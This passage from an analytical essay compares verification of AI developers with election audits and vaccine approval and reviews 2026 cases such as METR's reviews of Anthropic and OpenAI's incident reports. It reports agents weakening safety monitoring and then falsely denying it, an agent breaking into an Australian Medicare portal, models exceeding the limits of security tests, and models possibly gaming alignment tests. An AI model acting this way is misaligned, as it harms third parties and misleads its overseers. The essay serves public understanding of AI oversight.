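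Republicans and independents strongly preferred that outside contractors do the audit, but Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to two reviews of the 2020 election. In Arizona, the Republican-controlled legislature hired a cybersecurity company called Cyber Ninjas. Election experts criticised its review for lacking impartiality and using inconsistent procedures, and Democrats attacked it as partisan, though its own hand count still found that Joe Biden had won Maricopa County. In Wisconsin, the Republican speaker of the Assembly hired Michael Gableman, a former state Supreme Court justice, whose review soon became just as contentious.

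The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a digital rights group, uses the term "sham reviews" for exercises after 2020 that seemed designed to damage confidence in the result. In a student thesis, *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence*, Gerenday (2022) found that partisan audits can lower confidence, especially among Democrats. Jaffe and colleagues didn't test whether the memory of Arizona and Wisconsin caused the party difference, but it is the most plausible explanation, since the parties agreed about most other features of an audit.

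In the AI experiments, people generally preferred outside assessors to developers, as Republicans and independents did here. The Democrats' reaction suggests that this preference is fragile. Two notorious reviews seem to have been enough to make a whole category of auditor look partisan to them, and a politically motivated audit of a well-known AI model might make uninvolved auditors look partisan too.

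### Explaining the procedure

More recent experiments have shown people more of how a check works and had better results. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings* reports a survey of more than 6,000 Americans shortly before the 2024 election. Some saw a visual summary of a real audit, and others saw one about recycling. Every version of the audit summary raised confidence in elections in the place it described. The version that explained the process in simple steps raised it most, and the one that focused on the results raised it least. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the null result in the earlier experiment, whose participants learned only that an audit had taken place, not what the auditors did.

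In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,400 Florida voters and showed some of them either their own county's audit report or an interactive website with audit results and ballot images. They conclude that seeing an audit can increase confidence, and that interactive formats are promising. Suspicious voters can also use the website to look at the ballot images themselves, which no system card allows readers to do with the tests it describes.

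More detail isn't always more convincing, though. In *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026) tested two videos about election security in Contra Costa County, California. One explained a few core protections, and the other went quickly through 48. On what appears to be a four-point scale, the first raised trust by 0.17 and the second by 0.08. Three posters had no detectable effect. This result suggests that a clear account of the few checks that matter most would raise public trust more than a 200-page system card, though specialists may find the card useful.

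The gains in these studies were also local. In a national experiment, Boudreau and colleagues showed people a video in which Stephen Richer, who then oversaw elections in Maricopa County, Arizona, explained how the county counts votes. The video raised trust in Maricopa's elections by about 0.27 on a four-point scale, with similar gains across parties, but barely changed trust in other elections. The Elections Group found no spillover. If AI audits work the same way, a convincing audit of one model would do little to raise trust in the developer's next model, which may be only a few months away.

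The effect of a single message did not last either. Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues found in *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections* that security videos increased trust even when unverified claims of fraud followed them, but the increase had disappeared a week later. Maricopa offers a more intensive alternative, a tour of its election facilities that takes about two hours. According to UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections*, the tours raised trust most among people who arrived sceptical. However, sceptics who choose to take a tour are probably easier to persuade than those who don't.

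In a field experiment with 14,000 voters before the 2022 midterm elections, Cao and Athey (2024) tested a message stressing that both parties oversee the election process. The message raised trust by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans, perhaps because they felt less need to take part. A believable assurance can therefore make people less vigilant. That is harmless if the assurance is true, but public attention is one of the few pressures on an AI developer to keep it true.

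### The effect of winning

A change in who holds power can affect confidence far more than any of these messages. *Contingent Confidence* (Clinton, 2025) reports a survey of 54,000 voters around the 2024 election. Although election procedures hadn't changed, the share of Republicans confident in the national vote count rose by 31 points after the networks projected that Trump would win, from roughly a quarter to more than half. Democrats' confidence fell by 12 points, even though Kamala Harris conceded promptly.

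Some of this may be reasonable, since a Republican who expected Democrats to rig the count had just seen strong evidence that they hadn't succeeded. But the most strongly partisan voters changed most, which Clinton sees as a sign of motivated reasoning. He also can't separate the effect of the result from the effect of what politicians said about it.

A poll reported by the Arizona Capitol Times (2025) found that 70% of Arizona voters trusted the fairness of upcoming elections, up 12 points from July 2021, when the Maricopa review was under way and only 40% of Republicans were confident. Independents had become the most sceptical group, at 58%. They also responded most to the audit summaries in the Elections Group's experiment. Perhaps more independents lacked information, whereas partisans' doubts depended on who was in charge. If so, explaining an audit of an AI developer would persuade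 people without firm views of the developer more easily than people who associate it with the opposing political side.

### Approving a vaccine

On 9 July 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available, Kreps, Prasad and colleagues asked 1,971 Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical vaccines or refuse both (*Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, 2020). The table shows how some of the vaccines’ features affected the chance that participants would choose one.

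| Feature | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% effective | 50% effective | +16 |
| Serious side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | +7 |
| Emergency authorisation by the FDA | Full approval | −3 |
| Developed in China | United States | −13 |
| Endorsed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Donald Trump | +9 |
| Endorsed by the World Health Organization (WHO) | Donald Trump | +6 |
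| Endorsed by Joe Biden | Donald Trump | +2 |

People's willingness to take a vaccine depended slightly on whether it had full FDA approval or only emergency authorisation, which allows a promising product to be used before full approval. It depended more on who endorsed the vaccine. Because every vaccine had an endorser, it isn't clear whether the CDC's endorsement attracted people or Trump's put them off. The difference between Biden's and Trump's endorsements could be due to chance, and this average across the whole sample may hide opposite reactions among Democrats and Republicans. Overall, Democrats were about 7 points more willing than Republicans to take a vaccine.

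*Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures* (Bokemper, Huber and colleagues, 2021) varied the approval date in one of two survey experiments. People thought the vaccine less safe and less effective when its approval was announced a week before the presidential election than when it was announced a week after. Their intention to take it was also 14% lower, according to the University of Washington's 2021 summary of the study. The date has no bearing on the vaccine's chemistry, but it is relevant to whether political pressure could have affected the decision. People who were generally confident in vaccines were especially sensitive to the timing, so political distrust was not confined to those who already disliked vaccination.

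An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, increased confidence among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The researchers told Medical Xpress that Democrats were more willing to follow his advice (*Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows*, 2020). Politicians' endorsements divided the people most confident in vaccines. Northeastern University's *Scientists and doctors are more effective vaccine influencers than politicians and celebrities* describes another study, in which politicians' support could increase resistance. *Endorsements vs. information*, which includes an October 2020 experiment with almost 15,000 people, similarly reports that endorsements can provoke a backlash, whereas information tends to move people of different parties in the same direction.

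Health agencies still had influence later on. *Assessing WHO's influence*, a 2025 conjoint experiment in Canada, Japan and the United States, found that endorsements from the WHO, the CDC, Oxford University and the Gates Foundation each made people willing to take a vaccine sooner. In Canada, the WHO's support had about as much effect as raising the vaccine's effectiveness from 50% to 90%. Each endorsement helped even when others were present, and a further independent report on an AI system should do the same. But these effects may not last, because confidence in an agency can depend on who runs it. Americans' confidence in their government to regulate AI, for example, shifted after the change of president.

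People don't always do what they say in experiments. The FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval on 23 August 2021. *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Bailey and Wilson, 2022) compared vaccinations over the next two and a half weeks with an estimate based on earlier American trends and on British data. The number of people who completed their vaccination was 77% higher than expected, but first doses were 16% lower, at 6.2 million instead of 7.4 million. Full approval may have reassured people who had already started without persuading the unvaccinated. But most second doses come three or four weeks after the first, so some of the rise may reflect how many people had started in early August. There is no sign in the first-dose figures that full approval won over people who had been refusing.

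### How AI differs

In the vaccine experiments, endorsements from experts with no obvious party worked better than those from politicians, and balanced oversight raised trust in elections. Both findings fit the theory that people trust those who seem to share their values, or at least don't seem to oppose them. The results of a check appeared to matter more for vaccines than for elections, since a vaccine's effectiveness counted for more than its endorser, while the number of errors in an audit hardly counted. This may be because people cared about the numbers that affected the outcome. Going from 50% to 90% effectiveness makes a big practical difference to the person taking the vaccine, while a hundred miscounted ballots almost never change who wins.

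It is much harder to say which numbers would show that an AI model is aligned than which would show that an election result is correct or a vaccine works. A ballot is for one candidate or the other, and the margin shows how many errors it would take to change the winner. A vaccine trial compares infections among people who received the vaccine and people who received a placebo. There is no agreed unit of misalignment and no agreed rate at which a model becomes unsafe. Mythos 5.1, for example, was more honest than its predecessors in one respect and less honest in another, and there is no equivalent of a vote margin for weighing the two.

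AI assessments also lack a settled procedure. State law can specify how many ballots to check and what to do if they don't match the reported results, while an AI assessor usually has to work out the tests and the terms of access with the developer. If an election audit finds a serious problem, officials can recount every ballot, but nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. Paper ballots also stay the same during an audit, whereas a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Even an honest and competent AI auditor therefore can't offer a guarantee like that of a risk-limiting audit, which can limit the chance of missing a wrong election outcome to 10%.

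Elections also have a losing candidate, who has a strong motive to find mistakes and can usually challenge the result in court. If she looks hard and finds nothing, her supporters have some reason to accept the count. A developer's rivals and critics have a similar motive, but they can't demand to see its tests.

An AI developer may pay for its own audit, but this weakness isn't unique to AI. Drug companies pay for their own trials and pay the FDA fees to review them, and election officials often audit their own counts. However, if the FDA rejects a vaccine, the company can't choose a different regulator or sell the vaccine anyway. An AI developer can often choose its assessor, limit what the assessor sees and release the model whatever the assessor concludes. An assessor that refuses payment, as Transluce does at OpenAI, removes one reason for suspicion, but the developer still has those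 powers.

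## Cases from 2026 in which assurances were checked or contradicted

Outside assessors have little power over an AI developer, but they can sometimes tell the public whether they believe its assurances. METR did this several times in 2026 with Anthropic's risk reports. Accidents, a leaked document and doubts among developers' own employees called other assurances into question that year.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic

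In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for the models it had in July. The argument depends on the claim that these models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. It judges hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone, but "very unlikely" based on all four together. The stronger rating is justified if the reasons are independent, but a model that was good at recognising tests could undermine several of them at once. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

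METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

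METR agreed with Anthropic but found the company's evidence inadequate, and a sceptic should consider these two findings separately. The suspicious neighbour thought there was a 50% chance that the auditor was captured. If he expects an honest reviewer to publish criticism this severe 60% of the time and a captured one 10% of the time (these numbers are also invented), he should lower his estimate that METR is captured to about 14% after reading the review. He then has more reason to accept the part of the verdict that favours Anthropic.

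But that part is mostly about the models' capabilities. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still be misaligned, so the neighbour can accept that July's models were unlikely to cause one while doubting that they were aligned. METR's main reason for agreeing will also stop applying as models improve. He can learn little from the verdict about Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and even less about later models.

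Readers who suspected that Anthropic's cuts to the public version hid something unflattering were right in this case. The company may still have had a good reason for the cuts, since details of what its monitoring missed could help someone evade it. But anyone who relied on the public version would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked.

The terms of the review also affect how informative it is. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after seeing the company's comments. A right of veto makes a favourable review less informative, because the company could have blocked a worse one, but it doesn't weaken a critical review in the same way.

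METR's next two publications show what can happen when an assessor gets more access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) concerns the danger of AI taking over the work of developing AI. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from earlier in the year, was harsher, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low.

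For the November work, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other non-public data. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In October, METR had seen fairly little and published all it wanted to. METR could verify more in November, but readers have to take its word for more. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

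Some critics don't think METR's word is good enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the October review, Gyges (2026) flatly says it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's criticism of Anthropic makes it less likely that friendship is softening its judgements. But Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and a candid review doesn't fix either problem.

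Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a perfectly independent auditor would have difficulty checking companies' assurances. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests might only mean that training taught the model to game them. This helps explain why METR could offer only a best guess.

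### OpenAI's incident reports and the Medicare breach

OpenAI has begun to publish accounts of its models' misbehaviour. By mid-October, according to Fortune, it had released 19 cases involving its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), most of them from May or June. On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

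In the most politically damaging case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking into medical spending, and OpenAI was using it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request.

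| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
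| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

(Albanese dated the breach to 18 July when he announced it. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, gives June, as the tabled documents do.)

OpenAI seems to have been unaware of the breach for much of that time, and found it while searching back through billions of agent runs. Its delay of at least 29 days between recording the incident and reporting it is harder to defend. The company then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The government was responsible for about another week of delay before the prime minister's office knew.

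Albanese complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman that the company had taken "way too long". According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had failed to notice the breach. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the incident a warning about technology developed without safeguards, but also said the data was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public anyway.

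OpenAI gave an assurance in its email that a review had found no evidence of the agent reaching patients' records or personal information. The government also said that the agent had accessed no personal information. However, ministers weren't confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, so they needed the company's help to check its account.

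This incident could improve a reader's opinion of OpenAI's integrity but lower their opinion of its ability. Australia hadn't noticed the breach, so OpenAI could probably have hidden it, but reported it instead. It deserves somewhat less credit because of the month's delay and its choice of inbox. If OpenAI had said in July that its agents were under control, it would have said so apparently without knowing that one of them had broken into a government system.

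Readers also can't tell from a list of 19 incidents how many there were. Even an honest search can miss some, as Anthropic found. On 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, the company noticed that the scan had missed a batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for outside review thus improved the company's disclosure before the reviewers had read the records, but someone who already distrusts Anthropic may remember only that its first count was wrong.

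In another case, an outside tester with its own access to the model was able to publish its findings before the developer did. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a security exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the runs don't show how often the public version would behave like this.

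Anthropic also had to back away from an assurance it gave Congress. In a letter, it had blamed incidents of this kind on a faulty test set-up and not on "misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the episode as one of several complaints by Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety. The set-up was faulty, since the models in the four incidents were told they had no internet access when they did. This explains how a model could reach a real system, but not why it carried on after reaching one.

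### Pauses and safety cases

In August OpenAI told reporters that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company denied it was simply reacting to a breach involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

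Anthropic argued in response that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, according to Cotra, Anthropic too had reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety. The assurance had lasted only five weeks, though the company may have learned something new in that time.

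OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It also dropped a planned release around then, according to the headline of the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

Pausing is expensive, so a company that cared only about speed would avoid it. But a company could also announce a pause and quietly carry on, since only insiders can see whether a training run has stopped. A cancelled release is a little easier to believe because customers can see that the product hasn't appeared, although they can't tell whether it was ever ready. Someone who hears about a pause learns that the company takes problems seriously, but also that it had a problem worth stopping for, and may reasonably end up more worried than before.

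During the second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, and would ideally amount to a safety case. In September, the company was still writing the framework and had a plan and some early guidelines. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described working procedures. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

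The public can't check the 35-second shutdown time, but an assessor inside the company could do so in an afternoon. That makes the claim much better suited to an audit than a statement that the overall risk is low, though it covers only a small part of what people worry about. A fast off switch is useful only if someone notices that a model is misbehaving, and nobody noticed the agent in the Medicare portal for weeks.

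### A government at odds with the developer

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government argued publicly about whether a new Anthropic model was safe. The government, in principle the obvious body to settle such a question, was a party to the dispute and had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models and over Claude's politics. Anthropic had a product to sell. A citizen who wanted to know whether the model was safe could find a reason to doubt either side.

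Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.60 chance that the model is safe, and the government then calls it unsafe. If she thinks officials are as fair and competent as the trusted auditor in the worked example, her estimate should fall to 0.16. If she instead thinks they dislike the company so much that they would condemn a safe model half the time and an unsafe one 90% of the time, her estimate should fall only to 0.45. If these hostile officials cleared the model, her estimate should rise to 0.88, about as high as the trusted auditor's approval would take it. When a government has quarrelled with a developer, its approval of the developer's model is therefore much stronger evidence than its condemnation.

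A supporter of the president might use the first set of numbers and an opponent the second, and both would be reasoning correctly from what they believe about the officials. But in a Verasight poll taken during the dispute, both Republicans and Democrats trusted the government over Anthropic to judge the model, Republicans by 38% to 9%. Distrusting one side in a dispute evidently doesn't make people trust the other. Some Democrats may have been thinking of the permanent agencies rather than the president, or may have thought that no company should judge its own product.

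### A leaked bill and doubts among staff

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which let readers compare the company's public support for independent testing with the wording it wanted in law. According to The Next Web, the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, a provision that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

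Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz found it stronger than a similar proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. A draft like this is likely to confirm many Americans' existing suspicion that AI companies propose regulation mainly to benefit themselves. A less suspicious reader might see it as an opening bid in a negotiation, in which the company asked for outside testing and also looked after its interests.

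Anthropic's Dario Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms at length. He agreed that the company could have handled the bill and the letter to Congress better, but argued that it had done far more for safety and made real sacrifices to do so. He said it had supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, delayed its Mythos model, filtered biological information very strictly, clashed with the Pentagon and refused to sell to companies based in China.

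These are costly signals, but Spence's test is whether they would cost an insincere company more. Delaying a model costs any company about the same. So does turning down Chinese customers, which may reflect a company's view of China more than its honesty about test results. Supporting a law does better on the test, since a company that expected to break it would have more to fear. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for many of these choices but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases, which would make those cases weaker evidence of sincerity.

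Calvin also complained that Anthropic's latest scaling policy, its published rules for handling more capable models, dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He may be right, but the change gives sceptics the same reason for doubt as Meta's decision to drop its fact-checkers.

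On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

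Employees' doubts carry unusual weight because employees can see the evidence and often stand to gain financially from a release. But "many employees" could mean a few dozen or several hundred, and the worried ones are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. Their doubts concern unreleased models, so they don't directly contradict what the companies say about the public ones. The doubts do bear on METR's verdict. If the risk in July was low mainly because the models were limited, a much more capable model needs a new argument that its risk is low.

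Before these events, Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson had looked for a gap between words and conduct at OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. George Washington University summarised their study in *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025). Only OpenAI and Google mentioned responsible AI or anything similar on their websites, and none of the four explained there how it shaped their chatbots or who was accountable for harm. Responsible AI terms made up 0.004% of the words in the technical documents of the three companies for which the summary gives a figure. The chatbots gave vague or evasive answers about fairness and democratic values.

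The study is weaker evidence about practice than the university's headline implies. An engineer can write a thorough report on deception tests without using the phrase "responsible AI", and a chatbot's vague answer reveals little about its training. The study did not include Anthropic. It does support the narrower complaint that companies advertise principles without explaining how those principles change what they do.

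### Did the cases change what people believe?

The main polls of 2026 were badly timed to show whether these events changed public trust. Verasight surveyed people only once, in the middle of the dispute over Anthropic's model, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. Annenberg's two waves both came before most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. Gallup found that trust in businesses fell between 2025 and 2026, but that fall may have had many causes, including worries about jobs and electricity bills.

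Even a well-timed poll might have missed an effect. If trust started at the 12% that Demand Progress found, and a pollster asked 1,000 people before an incident and another 1,000 afterwards, chance alone could produce a difference of almost three points. Trust would therefore have to fall by about a quarter before anyone could be sure it had fallen. Many people also never hear of these events, which would explain why so many of Verasight's respondents had no opinion on the dispute.

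The cases alone can't settle the matter, because nobody can observe what the same public would have believed if the Medicare breach had stayed secret. The events also came close together, during an election campaign in which AI was an issue, so a change in opinion after one of them might be due to another. Albanese's anger shows how one politician reacted in public, and he may have distrusted OpenAI already. Even the Chernobyl disaster, which was far worse than any of these events, had only a modest effect on the attitudes that Eiser and his colleagues measured.

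A pollster could do better by asking a few hundred people the same questions every month, to have a baseline before the next incident comes to light. A cheaper method is to find surveys that happened to be running when a story broke and compare answers given just before with those given just after. Neither group knew the news was coming, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment, provided that similar sorts of people responded before and after.

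Well-known cases are also a poor guide to how often assurances are false. Reporters wrote about the Medicare portal because an agent broke into it, and nobody writes about the thousands of government websites that agents visited without incident. People who judge developers by the news therefore hear about a much larger share of their disclosed failures than of their successes.

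## What outside verification could offer a sceptical public

An auditor can give a fairer picture of a model than a list of scandals does, because an auditor can also count the uneventful cases that never reach the news. How much the result should persuade a sceptic depends on what the auditor could see and whether the public would have heard about a failure.

### What each level of audit can establish

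Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI developers into four "assurance levels". At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
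| 2 (moderate) | Months or more; samples of test logs, records of computer use, internal safety cases, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years; full access to models, decisions and relevant internal messages | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
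| 4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year and thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that test models or promote audits, such as METR, Transluce and Fathom, so they stand to benefit if demand for audits grows.

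For a distrustful public, the important step is from level 2 to level 3. An auditor at the lower levels can catch a careless company but has to assume that it isn't actively deceiving anyone. Such an audit can ease doubts about a developer's ability, but someone who doubts its integrity needs level 3 or 4. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party wouldn't rely even on level 3 when the stakes were very high.

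Suppose a developer claims that its model does not deceive users. At level 1, an auditor could spend three weeks trying to provoke deception and report finding none. At level 2, the auditor could also rerun some of the developer's own tests and search the logs for bad results the company had left out. Level 3 auditors would follow every major training run and release for years, and level 4 auditors would also look for falsified records. But the levels mainly address deception by the company, and even an honest company can be wrong about its model. Unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques are among the problems a level 3 audit can miss.

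An accurate audit of one system can also be misleading about the company. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards, so an audit of the public version of ChatGPT could have gone well and still missed it. Even the audited system's behaviour can change within days if it is given a new tool or a filter is relaxed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, and to attach conditions to each conclusion so that it lapses when something important changes.

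### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In other industries, companies and individuals who choose and pay their own auditors tend to get lenient ones. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects the evidence. The best is a two-year randomised trial in which environmental audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a central pool instead of by the firm they audited. Car owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to move to stations that pass more cars. Across nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

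An auditor is even less independent when it also sells other services to the same client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor sees, and faces few consequences afterwards. They give an example from AI in which HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of a single assessment, with no independent testing of its data or models. Readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report.

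Transluce avoids the payment problem at OpenAI by taking no fee, but OpenAI still invited it and approves its staff. A central fund could address both payment and selection by charging developers according to their size and assigning the auditors itself. Without such a fund, an auditor specialising in the most capable models would struggle to be independent because there are so few clients. Accountants often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor whose only clients were five AI developers of equal size would get 20% of its fees from each.

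A government could also do the auditing itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft and for cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Public bodies tend to do more of the work where the risks are serious and uncertain, the information is sensitive, and safety is expensive to verify. By that reasoning, public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a company's governance and security and test its models from the outside. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The comparison doesn't measure which arrangement catches more problems.

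Stein and colleagues treat public bodies as potentially the most independent auditors, but most Democrats and most Republicans lack confidence in the US government to regulate AI. Which party was more distrustful changed when the president did. An agency could run the fund and assign the auditors without grading any models, which would leave fewer decisions for either party to suspect. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with several governments able to appoint and remove board members. That might protect it from any one administration, though American voters who dislike foreign influence could object.

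### Whether anyone would hear of a failure

A favourable audit is weak evidence if an unfavourable one would have been kept secret. Suppose half of all developers, whether or not their models are safe, hire the trusted auditor from the worked example and publish the verdict only if it is good. A reader who hears nothing can't tell whether the model failed an audit or never had one. If she starts with a 0.60 probability that the model is safe, silence should lower it only to 0.48, whereas an unfavourable report would have lowered it to 0.16. If every developer had to undergo an audit and publish the verdict, she could treat silence as a failure.

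Auditors also tend to let a company fix problems before publishing their report. This makes models safer, but it can leave the public with a series of clean reports and no sign that the auditors ever objected. Auditors could publish the original findings alongside the fixes. In the election experiments, disclosing a few errors did little harm to confidence, so honest developers may have less to fear from such disclosure than they think.

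Some material has to stay private, such as details that would help someone steal a model or evade its monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary was fair. Readers would have to trust the auditor but not the company's editing. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it withheld, as financial auditors do.

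### Legal duties

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters (2025). They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The public will also be able to report incidents to this office, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

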